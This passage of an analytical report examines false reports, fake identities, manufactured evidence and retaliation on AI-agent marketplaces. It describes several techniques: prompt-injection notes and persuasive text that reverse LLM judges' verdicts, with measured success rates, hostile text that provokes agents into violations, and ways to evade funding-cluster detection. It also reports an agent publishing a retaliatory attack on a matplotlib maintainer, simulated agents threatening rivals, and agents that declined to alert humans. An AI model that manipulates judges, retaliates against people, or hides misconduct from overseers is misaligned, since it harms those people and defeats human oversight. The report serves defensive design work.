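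The BSC figure also comes from only 154 of the 3,510 agents with flagged ratings, because the rest had no other ratings for comparison. To find competitive false reporting, a researcher would need to know whether the funder owned a rival agent, whether the same wallets praised that rival, and whether the low scores arrived when the two agents were competing for work. Xiong and colleagues didn't test these connections. Their results are good evidence that a few parties produced most of the ratings on BSC and Base, but they provide little evidence of those parties' motives.

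### How many honest raters did the method flag?

Nobody knows how many of the flagged raters are fake, because there is no independent list of honest and fake raters to check the results against. The method flagged about 2,784 raters on Base, which is only an upper limit on the number of fake ones there. The method does not appear to exclude the wallets of exchanges, whose customers can look like a group.

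The estimate depends heavily on how often honest raters share a funder. Suppose every fake rater on Base shares a funder with other raters, and so do half of the honest ones. A flagged share of 90.6% would then mean that about 81% of raters were fake and about 290 honest ones were wrongly flagged. But if nine in ten honest raters share a funder, only 6% of raters would be fake, and about 2,600 honest ones would have been flagged. The repetitive behaviour of the largest groups makes the second scenario unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the many raters in small groups.

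Anyone can send money to a wallet, so an attacker could also make an honest rater look like part of a fake group by being the first to pay the rater's new wallet. An attacker who knows about the method can evade it, with some extra work, by funding each fake identity from a different source. The method probably worked well on wallets whose owners weren't trying to hide from it, but it would work less well once platforms began using it to decide whose reports to believe.

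Capping a funding group's influence would do less harm than deleting its ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend such a cap, and they also recommend extending the ban on rating one's own agent to all wallets in the owner's funding group. If 300 customers of one exchange were grouped together and complained about a dangerous agent, deletion would remove every complaint, while a cap would leave at least one. However, their complaints still wouldn't satisfy a rule that required four independent reports.

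### Tying agents to a person or company

The most direct solution is to have an authority link every agent to a person or company. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended this kind of certification or described the problem without offering a solution. It also notes that certification is the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring each party gets exactly one identity.

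A platform can let each owner run more than one agent. If a company runs 40 agents, the platform can treat their reports against the same target as a single complaint and apply a penalty against one agent to the other 39. This restores the deterrent that throwaway accounts remove, and it makes whitewashing harder because a new agent inherits its owner's record.

The main drawbacks of binding are lost privacy and exclusion. Someone has to check documents and store the results, and people without acceptable documents can't take part. A trusted intermediary could keep owners' names from the public, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but it would be a valuable target for thieves and could silence any agent by withdrawing its credentials. Owners can also get around binding by setting up extra companies or paying to use other people's names. Binding also doesn't stop a campaign by real people, like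 the network in Vietnam that reported government critics mostly from genuine accounts.

Many systems rely on an authority without describing it that way. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisations that assign them. A change in how those addresses worked could weaken the network's defences even if the network itself did not change. ClawHub similarly relied on GitHub accounts, so apart from a week's wait, its protection against fake publishers was only as good as GitHub's protection against fake accounts.

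Linking agents to their owners is hardest in open environments, where strangers' agents meet and no governing authority can require every owner to register. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these environments from those where a single organisation runs all the agents and those where several organisations' agents operate under shared rules. A single organisation knows which agents it runs, and a group of organisations can agree on how to identify theirs. The paper includes standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that safer systems will depend on.

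### Limiting how far trust can travel

Another approach lets anyone create identities but limits the total trust those identities can receive. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to control payments between agents in this way. Each link in its network has a capacity, the amount of money one agent is willing to risk on another. A payment goes through only if the chains of links from buyer to seller have enough combined unused capacity.

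Their basic example has two honest agents, A and C, and a malicious agent, B, with four fake identities. Two links lead from the honest agents into B's group, each with a capacity of 10. B can claim that its fake identities trust one another up to 1,000, but any payment from A or C to the group still has to cross one of those two links. The most A and C can have at risk is therefore 20, however many fake identities B creates.

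AgentValve avoids the problem with maximum flow by reserving capacity as payments are made. If A pays the first fake identity 10 units, the contract reserves 10 units on the links the payment relied on. Once payments to the group have used all 20 units, the contract rejects the next one, whichever identity it is for. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved capacity becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost. If the buyer gives no feedback, the capacity becomes available again after a deadline.

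In tests, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities. The possible loss grew in proportion to the number of fakes under rules that counted praise, and stayed constant under AgentValve. AgentValve's design guarantees this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. AgentValve's limit applies only to money at risk at any one time. A seller who satisfies several customers earns more capacity and can later cheat for a larger amount, and may do so repeatedly if customers don't notice before the deadline.

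New sellers, including honest ones, have to pay a fee to enter. For example, a seller can pay a non-refundable 10 units to receive a link of 10 from an agent that the system treats as honest. Splitting the fee among many fake identities doesn't gain the seller any more trust. This is a precise version of the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered, because it matches the amount that a newcomer could steal at first.

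The contract also rejects honest buyers' payments when the network has too few links. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. In 44 cases, the links could not have carried the payment under any rules. Even with the most generous limits tested (ten links per chain and eight chains per payment), only 50 payments went through. In a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, all payments went through. AgentValve would therefore be least practical in a young market, where agents know little about one another and need help most.

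### Does limiting trust also limit false accusations?

AgentValve only partly limits the harm from fake identities, because it never checks whether a buyer's complaint is true. Suppose a competitor creates a new buyer, pays an honest seller 10 units through one of the agents assumed to be honest, and then complains falsely. The seller loses 10 units of the trust that other buyers could have used to reach it, but keeps the competitor's 10 units of money. Creating more fake buyers doesn't lower the price of this attack, which is a large improvement on a registry where a false rating costs a fraction of a cent.

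An attacker spends less per unit of damage when its false complaint affects a long chain. Suppose the system allows chains of up to six links. A fake buyer pays an honest seller 10 units and praises it, which creates a link of 10 from the buyer into the honest part of the network. The buyer then sends 10 units through a chain of six links to another of the attacker's identities. The first link enters the honest part, the next four run between honest agents, and the last leads back out. After a false complaint, each of the six links loses 10 units. The attacker has destroyed 4 × 10 = 40 units of trust between honest agents at a cost of 10, since it paid the second 10 to itself.

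Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can destroy trust worth at most its payments to honest agents multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. With a maximum of six links, the limit is five times the payments, though they note that the true worst case is four times. Shorter chains reduce the damage but also block more honest payments. In the network built from Ethereum transactions, five chosen attackers destroyed an average of 3.6 times what they had paid when chains could have up to eight links. These figures count gross payments, so an attacker who got a refund, or who wanted the service anyway, might lose very little.

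An attacker can also do harm without accusing anyone, by reserving a chain, giving no feedback until the deadline, and reserving the same chain again as soon as the capacity is released. Honest buyers can't use those links in the meantime. If the payments go to the attacker's own identities, each round costs it only transaction fees. The researchers suggest limiting requests from less trusted agents, but leave a full solution to future work.

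A marketplace could apply the same idea to reports instead of payments. SumUp, an older system that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses flows of trust to limit the influence of fake accounts on votes. A marketplace could similarly choose a few agents and calculate how much trust flows from them to all of a target's accusers combined. In the three-agent example, if the marketplace chose A and C, reports from B and its four fake identities could never have a combined weight above 20. B's group could get a rival restricted without help if the threshold were 15, but it would need honest accusers to join it if the threshold were 30.

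The operator would have to set this threshold without knowing which links lead to attackers, since B may behave well until it files its first false report. A high threshold would be safer for compliant agents. But customers whom an agent cheated on their first purchase would receive hardly any trust, so their reports might never meet the threshold.

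## Manufactured evidence and what counts as proof

A platform that can check whether an accusation is true has less need to count the accusers or ask who they are. In the DeepMind experiment, one agent's test file was enough to show that the grader accepted fraudulent proofs. To defeat such a check, an attacker has to manipulate the evidence so that even a careful verifier restricts a well-behaved agent. The attacker might invent dealings, plant signs that a rival cheated, or provoke the rival's agent into breaking a rule.

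### Invented dealings

On the ERC-8004 registry, anyone can pose as a dissatisfied customer. A rater can attach a file with details of a payment or task, but the registry neither requires these details nor checks them. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BSC declared neither a payment nor a task. Even the payments that were declared may not be real, because the researchers counted any payment field that wasn't empty, and a rater could have typed anything there.

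Some raters may have been real customers who didn't attach a receipt, so the researchers checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer used for x402 payments in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2% had. The rest could still include customers who paid another way or used a free service.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. A receipt would show that one wallet paid another a certain amount at a certain time, but not what the payer asked for, whether the agent delivered it, or whether the two wallets belong to different people. An owner could therefore pay their own agent and then rate it. A hostile rater would have to buy something first, but this would often be cheap, since the typical paid agent on Base had earned less than a dollar.

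Genuine buyers can also lie. *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes sellers who bought a rival's product, set it on fire, then posted a photograph and claimed the product had exploded. Amazon was quick to suspend sellers over safety claims. These buyers could have given a verifier both a receipt and a photograph, but that evidence would not have shown who started the fire.

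Requiring receipts would also exclude people harmed by an agent they never hired, such as the owner of a website it broke into. A platform could reasonably demand a receipt for a rating of service, but not for a report that the agent broke a rule.

### Fake praise for a rival

Rules against fraud give attackers another way to frame a competitor. *Dirty Dealing in the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (Dzieza, 2018) describes how a rival framed Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. One morning in August 2018, Plansky found that his scopes had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. They usually got about one review a day, and many of the new ones described a different scope. Plansky reported the reviews to Amazon, and most disappeared within days. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, froze the money in his account and removed his listings.

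The reviews were fake, so checking them more carefully would not have helped Plansky. Amazon was wrong about who had arranged them. A seller is the obvious suspect when its products receive fake praise, but once a platform punishes sellers for such praise, rivals also have a reason to buy it for those sellers' products.

Penalizing sellers for fake reviews can make those reviews less reliable as evidence of guilt. Suppose 40 sellers a year buy fake praise for themselves and nobody buys it for a rival, so every seller with fake reviews is guilty. The platform then starts suspending sellers who have fake reviews. Of the 40 sellers, 30 stop, but 15 other sellers each buy fake praise for a different competitor to get that competitor suspended. Now 25 sellers have fake reviews, and 15 of them (60%) are victims.

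Clumsy fake reviews should make a verifier more likely to suspect a frame-up, since people who buy praise for themselves usually want it to look real. Plansky's decision to report the fake reviews was also some evidence in his favour. But if reporting fake reviews guaranteed immunity, guilty sellers would start reporting the ones they had bought.

PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* describes a more recent complaint, in which the seller blamed sabotage by a competitor in a support forum post. The article compares this with a practitioner's argument that anyone who knows the right words can steer Amazon's automated moderation. The seller's post is weak evidence that a competitor was responsible, but the seller and the practitioner both describe a system that responds faster to certain signals than to explanations of them.

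If an agent registry suspended agents whose praise came from wallets with a common funder, a competitor could get a rival suspended by having 20 linked wallets praise it on Base, for about five cents in rating fees. Discarding the suspicious ratings would be safer, because an innocent agent would lose nothing it had earned. But an owner who risks losing only the fake ratings can keep buying more, so the registry may still want to punish owners who bought them. To do that, it needs evidence connecting the owner to the purchase. A payment from the owner's wallet to the raters is fairly strong evidence, and much stronger than a shared funder, because somebody with the owner's key must have approved it.

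### Provoking a real violation

Agents built on language models read text from strangers, and hostile text can sometimes lead them to do things their owners have forbidden. An attacker can provoke an agent this way and then truthfully report that it broke a rule. A verifier would confirm the report, and the platform would restrict the agent and count that as a success.

Most of the blame belongs to the attacker. The agent's owner may share it, for example if they gave the agent access to files it didn't need or ignored a known weakness. The company that built the underlying model may also share it if it overstated the model's resistance to hostile text.

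Whether the restriction is a mistake depends on its purpose. If strangers can talk an agent into sending them customers' files, suspending it until its owner fixes the problem protects those customers, whoever was to blame. But the incident is a poor reason to mark the agent permanently as dishonest or stop its owner from registering another. The restriction may also be unfair if the platform applies it to only one agent. If 100 agents would all have failed in the same way, suspending only the one someone targeted sends its customers to 99 equally vulnerable agents, so the platform should at least test the others.

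If verifiers took fault into account, every owner of a rule-breaking agent could claim that someone had provoked it, and a dishonest owner could plant hostile text as an alibi. To assess such a claim, a verifier needs to see what the agent received as well as what it did. In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, the verifier saw the rules, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds, and the reporter's stated reason. The agents could send one another private messages, but the verifier didn't see the ones the accused had received, so it had no direct way to tell whether another agent had provoked a violation.

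A platform that traces the hostile text to the reporter could restrict the reporter as well. It would need an exception for security researchers, who provoke agents to find their weaknesses. To identify them, it could check whether the reporter warned the agent's owner privately before asking for a restriction.

### Violations that anyone can recompute

Framing an agent is harder when anyone can repeat the check. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes such a system for hospitals that train a shared medical model without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and submits an update, a long list of changes to the model's numbers. Several other hospitals then vote on whether to accept it. A dishonest hospital could damage a rival's reputation by voting against its good updates, an attack known as bad-mouthing.

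Before revealing its update, each hospital publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the update does. It also publishes four numbers, one for the size of the changes in each of the model's four parts. The public record determines who votes on whom. Each voter divides each of the hospital's four numbers by the corresponding median for the other updates the voter holds, and rejects the update if at least two of the ratios are above 2.5 or below 0.1.

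Suppose the medians are 10, 8, 6 and 4, and a hospital's numbers are 12, 8, 9 and 4. Dividing each number by its median gives 1.2, 1, 1.5 and 1, so the update passes. If a voter rejects it for its size, anyone can repeat the division and see that the vote was dishonest. The hospital needs no witnesses for this, however many voters tell the same lie.

The voters also check whether an update points in roughly the same direction as the others. Outsiders can't repeat this check because only the assigned voters receive the updates. But a rejected hospital can challenge the vote, and the voter must then reveal what it based the vote on or lose the challenge. The system permanently removes any voter proven dishonest. It can only suspend a hospital whose updates repeatedly fail the checks, at first for five rounds, because an unusual mix of patients can make honest updates look strange.

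Abed and colleagues simulated 20 participants, of whom 3, 6 or 9 voted against every update they were assigned. The system removed all the dishonest voters and none of the honest participants. These attackers were crude because their votes contradicted the evidence they published. A more careful attacker could invent a direction figure that matched its vote, and the false figure would stand until the victim challenged it. All the removals came from mismatched votes, so the experiment did not test the challenge procedure.

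Recomputing a vote also shows only that the voter followed the rule, and the rule can give the wrong answer. In another test, attackers reversed the direction of their own updates. The system excluded 11% of honest updates when 8 of the 20 participants were attackers, and 96% when 10 were. Ten attackers were enough to shift the medians and make honest updates look abnormal, so anyone who repeated the calculations would have got the same wrong result.

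The system's rule against copying may be open to a similar abuse. It permanently removes a hospital whose hash matches one that another hospital published first. Abed and colleagues argue that no honest participant can trigger this rule. But if a rival could see a new hash and publish it before its owner did, the owner would look like the copier. If each hospital included its identity in what it hashes, the owner could show that the update was its own.

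### Violations that need judgement

Most rules for agents can't be applied by calculation alone. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents were not allowed to misrepresent products or shame users about their bodies. If an agent advertises a cream as "clinically proven", its log shows exactly what it wrote, but whether the claim is misleading depends on what the trial found and how readers will understand it.

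Even in the fishery, where every harvest was recorded as a number, the agents' rule was to keep fish populations healthy for the long term. A platform could replace this with a limit of 11 fish per agent, and anyone could then check a report of overfishing. But if only 500 fish remained after a harvest, 125 new ones would appear and 20 agents could take 220 in the next round, so they could destroy the fishery without breaking the rule. A precise limit protects compliant agents from false reports, but it also lets agents cause harm that the people who set it didn't foresee.

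### Signed logs and missing context

Logs are most useful in disputes about what an agent did. If an agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, anyone can check that a message was signed with that key and that nobody has changed it since. A reporter who invents a message can't produce a valid signature for it.

A reporter can mislead with genuine, signed messages by choosing which ones to show. Suppose an agent teaching a customer to recognise fraud explains the exercise in one message and writes a sample scam in the next. If a reporter submits only the second message, its signature is valid and the agent appears to be attempting fraud. A log in which each message includes a hash of the previous one would reveal a gap in the middle, but a reporter could still start the excerpt too late or end it too early. The verifier needs to see the whole exchange, or at least to let the accused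 agent supply the rest.

The accused agent's owner can be just as selective. An owner who controls the log can delete an embarrassing entry before anyone else sees it, or keep two versions and produce the more favorable one. Publishing a hash of each entry as the agent works would make this harder, because the owner would later have to produce entries that match. The hashes wouldn't reveal an action the agent never logged, so the platform or the other party would need to keep a record too.

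ERC-8004 includes a limited version of these protections. A rater who attaches a file can publish its hash, which lets readers check that the file hasn't changed but not that its contents are true. Anyone can also respond to a rating, so an accused agent can supply missing context. But responses don't affect the registry's average, and a customer who looks only at the score won't see them.

A verifier can also miss context without anyone trying to hide it. If it reads only the last three rounds, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, it won't see an explanation the agent gave four rounds ago. Longer logs would help, but they may contain customers' private information, and some model judges become less accurate as the text gets longer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found that one small judge's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the material grew from about 4,000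 to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

### Persuading the judge

When there are too many reports for people to read, a platform may use a language model as its verifier. The model reads the reporter's accusation and the accused agent's messages, which serve as evidence, so either party can write text intended to sway it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that an adversary could target their verifiers this way, but they didn't test it.

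Subramanian tested a blunt form of manufactured evidence on models judging which of two answers was better. He added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the judge, and counted how often it reversed a verdict that the judge would otherwise have got right. All the judges were told to ignore claims about grading. Some were decision models, which are cheap to run and return only a choice, a score or a probability.

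| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|
| Versions of Claude and GPT-5.6 | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Five most resistant decision models | 0% to 4.7% |
| Nine other decision models | 16.7% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 77.3% |

One of the Claude models, Haiku 5.5, became more accurate when the note was present, rising from 74.6% to 88.1%. It seems to have treated the note as a sign that the answer was bad. That inference is reasonable, but an attacker might be able to exploit it. If an honest agent quoted such a note while summarising a customer's message, a judge that made the same inference could count the quotation against the agent.

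Stronger models were much easier to influence in less obvious ways. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone, without changing its content, reversed most verdicts. An owner whose agent has been wrongly suspended may well write an angry defence. Subramanian's judges were comparing answers, not deciding whether someone had broken a rule, so the rates could be quite different in a real dispute.

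Skilled argument can also mislead a judge without any false facts. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) added outside comments that argued for a different reading of the facts already in the record. The comments reversed 34.7% of the correct decisions made by Jev, a commercial decision model, and between 47% and 67% for five other decision models. Jev was most vulnerable on questions about long stories, where the comments reversed 66% of its correct decisions, compared with 22% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. If the same is true of reports, dishonest argument is most likely to succeed in the cases that require the most judgement.

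These rates are high enough to make false reports profitable despite a substantial penalty. The earlier competitor, who stood to gain $200 and risked a $50 penalty, would earn about $36 on average from filing with a 34.7% chance of success, but would lose about $45 with a 2.3% chance. The attackers in Wang and colleagues' study could try many comments and see how each affected the judge's answer, so a platform could lower the success rate by hiding the judge's confidence and limiting repeated attempts.

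People may disagree about the right verdict in hard cases, so a platform can't simply count its judge's errors. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, instead examines how decisions change with the quality of the advocate on each side. A platform could do the same by giving its judge one case several times and varying the quality of each party's argument. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a test of how a judge responds when someone challenges its verdict by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagree, or arguing for the other answer. The test distinguishes judges that give way to any objection, and so would favour whichever party spoke last, from those that an objector can lead to a chosen result.

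Wang and colleagues' defence is to ask the judge again without the outside comments and use that answer. Since the comments can't affect the second answer, this blocked every attack they replayed. But it also blocks comments that point out real mistakes, unless a trusted reviewer passes them on. A platform could adapt the method by using a report only to choose which agent and messages to examine, without showing the judge the reporter's argument. The judge would then miss some useful explanations, such as why an ordinary-looking message had deceived a customer.

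This would protect the judge from the reporter but not from the accused agent. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that the record is trustworthy, but in a dispute about an agent's behaviour, much of the record is text that the agent wrote. The judge has to read an advertisement to decide whether it is misleading, so a rule-breaking agent can put its defence there.

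## Retaliation against those who report

A verifier can only check reports that somebody files, so an agent that breaks the rules doesn't have to fool the verifier if it can make its victims afraid to complain. The agent or its owner can threaten victims before they file anything, or respond to a report by filing a counter-report against the reporter or giving it a bad rating on the same platform. Owners can also retaliate outside the platform, for example by suing the reporter, refusing to do business with it or publishing an attack on it.

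A platform can find counter-reports in its own records, but a successful threat leaves much less evidence, because the victim never files the report and the threatening party never has to carry out the threat.

Some counter-reports are justified, since a falsely accused agent has a real complaint against its accuser. A platform also can't safely ignore every report against a party that has just filed one. If it did, a rule-breaking agent that expected a customer to complain could report the customer first, and the platform would dismiss the customer's true report as revenge.

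### When honest reporters stay silent

Let b be what someone gains by filing an honest report, c the effort it takes, r the chance of retaliation and L the loss if it comes. Filing is worthwhile when

b > c + rL

For most honest reporters, b is small because the main benefit goes to future customers. The reporter may get a refund, or just the satisfaction of warning others. A competitor who files a false report may gain much more.

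Suppose that agents on a marketplace have wronged 100 customers. Eighty of them would each gain $3 by reporting, and the other 20, who lost more, would each gain $15. Twenty competitors each expect to earn $20 on average from a false report, allowing for the chance that a verifier rejects it. Filing a report takes effort worth $1, and retaliation would cost any reporter $100.

| Chance of retaliation | Cost of reporting (c + rL) | Honest reports | False reports | Share that are false |
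|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | $6 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 15% | $16 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 20% | $21 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the example, a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation silences four honest customers in five and no competitors. The total number of reports falls from 120 to 40, which an operator could easily mistake for better behaviour by the agents. A high enough risk stops the false reports too, but only after it has stopped all the honest ones. The example also understates the problem because it gives everyone the same risk of retaliation, r. A competitor can report from a throwaway account, while a customer who has to prove that it hired the agent usually can't.

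A retaliatory rating does the most harm to agents with short records. If an agent has four ratings averaging 95, one retaliatory rating of zero lowers its average to 76. With 200 ratings, the average would fall only to about 94.5. An established agent that cheats a newcomer can therefore exchange bad ratings with it and see almost no change in its own average.

Reporters may also wait for others to go first. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002), a study of eBay, raises the possibility of "stoning", in which buyers become more willing to criticise a seller who has recently received other criticism. Fear of retaliation could produce this pattern. If an agent's owner has time to retaliate against only two people, someone who is one of two complainants is certain to be targeted, while someone who is one of ten has a 20% chance. Honest complaints might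 then arrive all at once after a long silence, and a system that looks for flag bombing would treat them as suspicious.

### What eBay sellers did to critical buyers

eBay's original system let the buyer and the seller rate each other after every sale, and it published each rating immediately. Resnick and Zeckhauser studied sales from the first half of 1999. Buyers left feedback more than half the time, and it was almost always positive. The two sides' ratings were also highly correlated, which suggested to Resnick and Zeckhauser that traders "reciprocate and retaliate". In a sample of 1,000 sellers followed for five months, 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once. Neither side could do much to punish the other by withholding future business, so a bad rating was the obvious weapon.

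A correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings is weak evidence of retaliation, though, because a lost parcel can leave both sides annoyed. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) looked at who rated first in about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, in seven countries. If shared bad experiences fully explained the correlation, the two ratings should agree about equally well whoever went first. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did.

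The timing also fits retaliation. When a seller left a negative rating after a negative one from the buyer, the median delay was 0.77 days. When the buyer's rating had been positive, it was 2.98 days.

The study's counts allow a rough estimate of the risk that a critical buyer faced. Bolton and colleagues call a rating problematic if it was negative, neutral or later withdrawn. Among sales that both sides rated, both ratings were problematic in 4,924 cases and only the buyer's was in 3,239. The seller rated second in more than 85% of the first group, and the buyer rated second in more than 70% of the second group. So when a buyer left a problematic rating first and the seller then rated the buyer, the seller's rating was also problematic at least 81% of the time. When the seller rated first and the buyer's rating was problematic, the seller's was also problematic less than 25% of the time.

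Some of that gap must be innocent, since sellers probably rated first mainly when a sale seemed to be going well. The 81% also leaves out buyers whose sellers never responded. But it's hard to explain the order, the speed and the size of the gap together without a good deal of retaliation.

Retaliation could hurt buyers because eBay combined the ratings people received as buyers and as sellers into one score, and about 65% of traders had been both. Agents that both hire and work for other agents would be in the same position.

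Bolton and colleagues suggest several motives for sellers who retaliated. Some were probably just angry. Others may have wanted to warn future buyers, who could see the retaliation in the seller's history. Sellers could also offer to withdraw their bad rating if the buyer withdrew the complaint, because eBay would remove feedback when both sides agreed. eBay presumably meant this rule to help people settle disputes, but it gave sellers another reason to retaliate. Any agent registry that lets raters withdraw their ratings, as ERC-8004 does, allows the same trade.

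None of this shows how many dissatisfied buyers said nothing. About 30% of buyers left no feedback, but some of them must have been content and just busy. Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that people's beliefs about a feedback system can matter more than how it works. For example, buyers might fear being sued for criticizing a seller even if no seller had ever sued over feedback.

### Threats between agents

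The hostile messages in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations varied by setting. Marketing agents tried to intimidate competitors, while fishers threatened to report competitors to gain leverage. The chatbots' messages were closer to sabotage. One chatbot told its opponent to answer a question about immigration policy by saying only that the United States should admit no more immigrants, apparently to make the opponent's answer worse.

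Such messages were rare, but the experiment gave agents little reason to retaliate. They never learned who had reported them, and under the remove-on-report rule a reported agent had no chance to retaliate and no future sales to protect. Threats could be much more common on a marketplace where an agent can see who gave it a bad rating and can keep trading afterward.

An agent can blackmail another by threatening to report it, whether or not the target has broken a rule. A guilty target may pay for the other agent's silence, and the platform then loses a report it needed. An innocent target has reason to pay only if a false report might succeed, so a verifier that rejects most false reports also protects compliant agents from blackmail. Suppose an innocent agent expects to earn $300 over the rest of the month and would lose that income if removed. If every report leads to removal, the agent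 should be willing to pay up to $300 to prevent one. If a verifier lets through only 2% of false reports, the agent should pay no more than $6.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026, an AI agent running on OpenClaw used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to submit code to matplotlib for a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice.

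Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from. They later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they would have turned it down anyway.

Shambaugh hadn't reported the agent for breaking a rule. Moderators and verifiers could face the same treatment he did, because they also make decisions that agents and their owners object to. If a platform's protections applied only to reporters, they wouldn't cover moderators and verifiers.

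The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his own account. His estimate is only an impression, and he had an interest in the result. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute containing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, but it withdrew the article and admitted the error. Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared because he already knew that the author was an AI agent and had several hours to write a rebuttal that day. Someone without that time or knowledge could have suffered much more damage.

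It is less certain who decided to attack him. Six days after the post appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. According to the operator, the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it mentioned comments from other people, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

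The agent's personality file included instructions not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary. It had no instruction to harm anyone, and one of its rules was not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the instruction not to back down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity at a pace he thinks a person could not have matched. This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those hours, and nobody can verify the operator's account.

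How easy the attack was may matter more to potential reporters than who ordered it. A person who wants revenge has to spend time researching the target and writing, and may calm down before finishing. An agent can do the work in minutes. Even if only one agent in 1,000 reacted like this, a maintainer who turned away 1,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one attack. It would also be hard to punish whoever was responsible. This operator was anonymous and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

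### Silence without threats

Agents may fail to report misconduct for reasons other than fear of retaliation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests some reasons why agents didn't report the Hugging Face incident, an attack in which some 700 OpenAI agents took part. A model searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting humans, none of which did.

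METR lists the main reasons in these cases. Some agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. A few treated the agents' own message board as the proper authority. One of them posted a call for urgent containment there after finding a private key in some logs.

Fear of retaliation isn't on the list. In terms of the reporter's condition, these agents seem to have expected reporting to bring little benefit and take a lot of effort, which would be enough to keep them silent even if r were zero. Many also wanted to help their fellow agents, which would have made reporting them less attractive. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of cases that a model picked out and summarised, and agents don't necessarily write down all their reasons.

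It does suggest that protecting reporters would not have been enough here. Hotlines make reporting easier for agents, but an agent that doesn't look for a way to reach a human won't find one. Telling agents in advance where to report, and that reporting is part of their job, might have helped more than promising anonymity.

### Showing both ratings at the same time

On eBay, a seller could wait to see how the buyer had rated them before rating the buyer. A platform can prevent this through blind or simultaneous disclosure, which hides both ratings until both sides have submitted one or the time for rating runs out. Without the deadline, a seller could keep a bad rating hidden forever by never rating the buyer. Neither side can be allowed to rate after the deadline, or the seller could wait for the buyer's rating to appear and then retaliate.

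Airbnb tested temporarily hiding reviews in a large experiment that Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz analysed. Some hosts and guests could see each review as soon as it arrived, while others had to wait until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. The delay led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings. The extra reviews probably came partly from curiosity, since writing one was the quickest way to see the other side's. However, the delay didn't reduce adverse selection, the tendency of poor sellers to stay in a market where buyers can't identify them.

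The experiment is encouraging for ratings, but simultaneous disclosure doesn't suit reports. A platform can't wait two weeks to act on a report of password theft in order to protect the reporter, and once it suspends the agent, the owner knows that somebody complained. Simultaneous disclosure also can't stop an agent that expects a bad rating from giving the customer one first. A dissatisfied customer would then be safer hiding its dissatisfaction until the ratings were submitted, which would give the agent no chance to fix the problem.

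A design that discourages retaliation can also discourage people from returning good ratings. On eBay, sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of those who hadn't. Bolton and colleagues warned that removing every opportunity for reciprocity could replace a shortage of bad ratings with an excess of them, because satisfied traders would have less reason to rate. Suppose an agent satisfies 95 of every 100 customers. If 70% of all customers leave ratings, 95% of its ratings are positive. If only 35% of the satisfied customers leave ratings but 70% of the others still do, only about 90% are positive, although the agent's work hasn't changed. Even so, the changes Bolton and colleagues tested in laboratory markets led to more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade.

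### Letting only one side rate

eBay chose another solution. In spring 2007 it added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative feedback at all. The argument for treating the two sides differently was that buyers took most of the risk. They paid before receiving the goods, while a seller whose buyer didn't pay still had the item.

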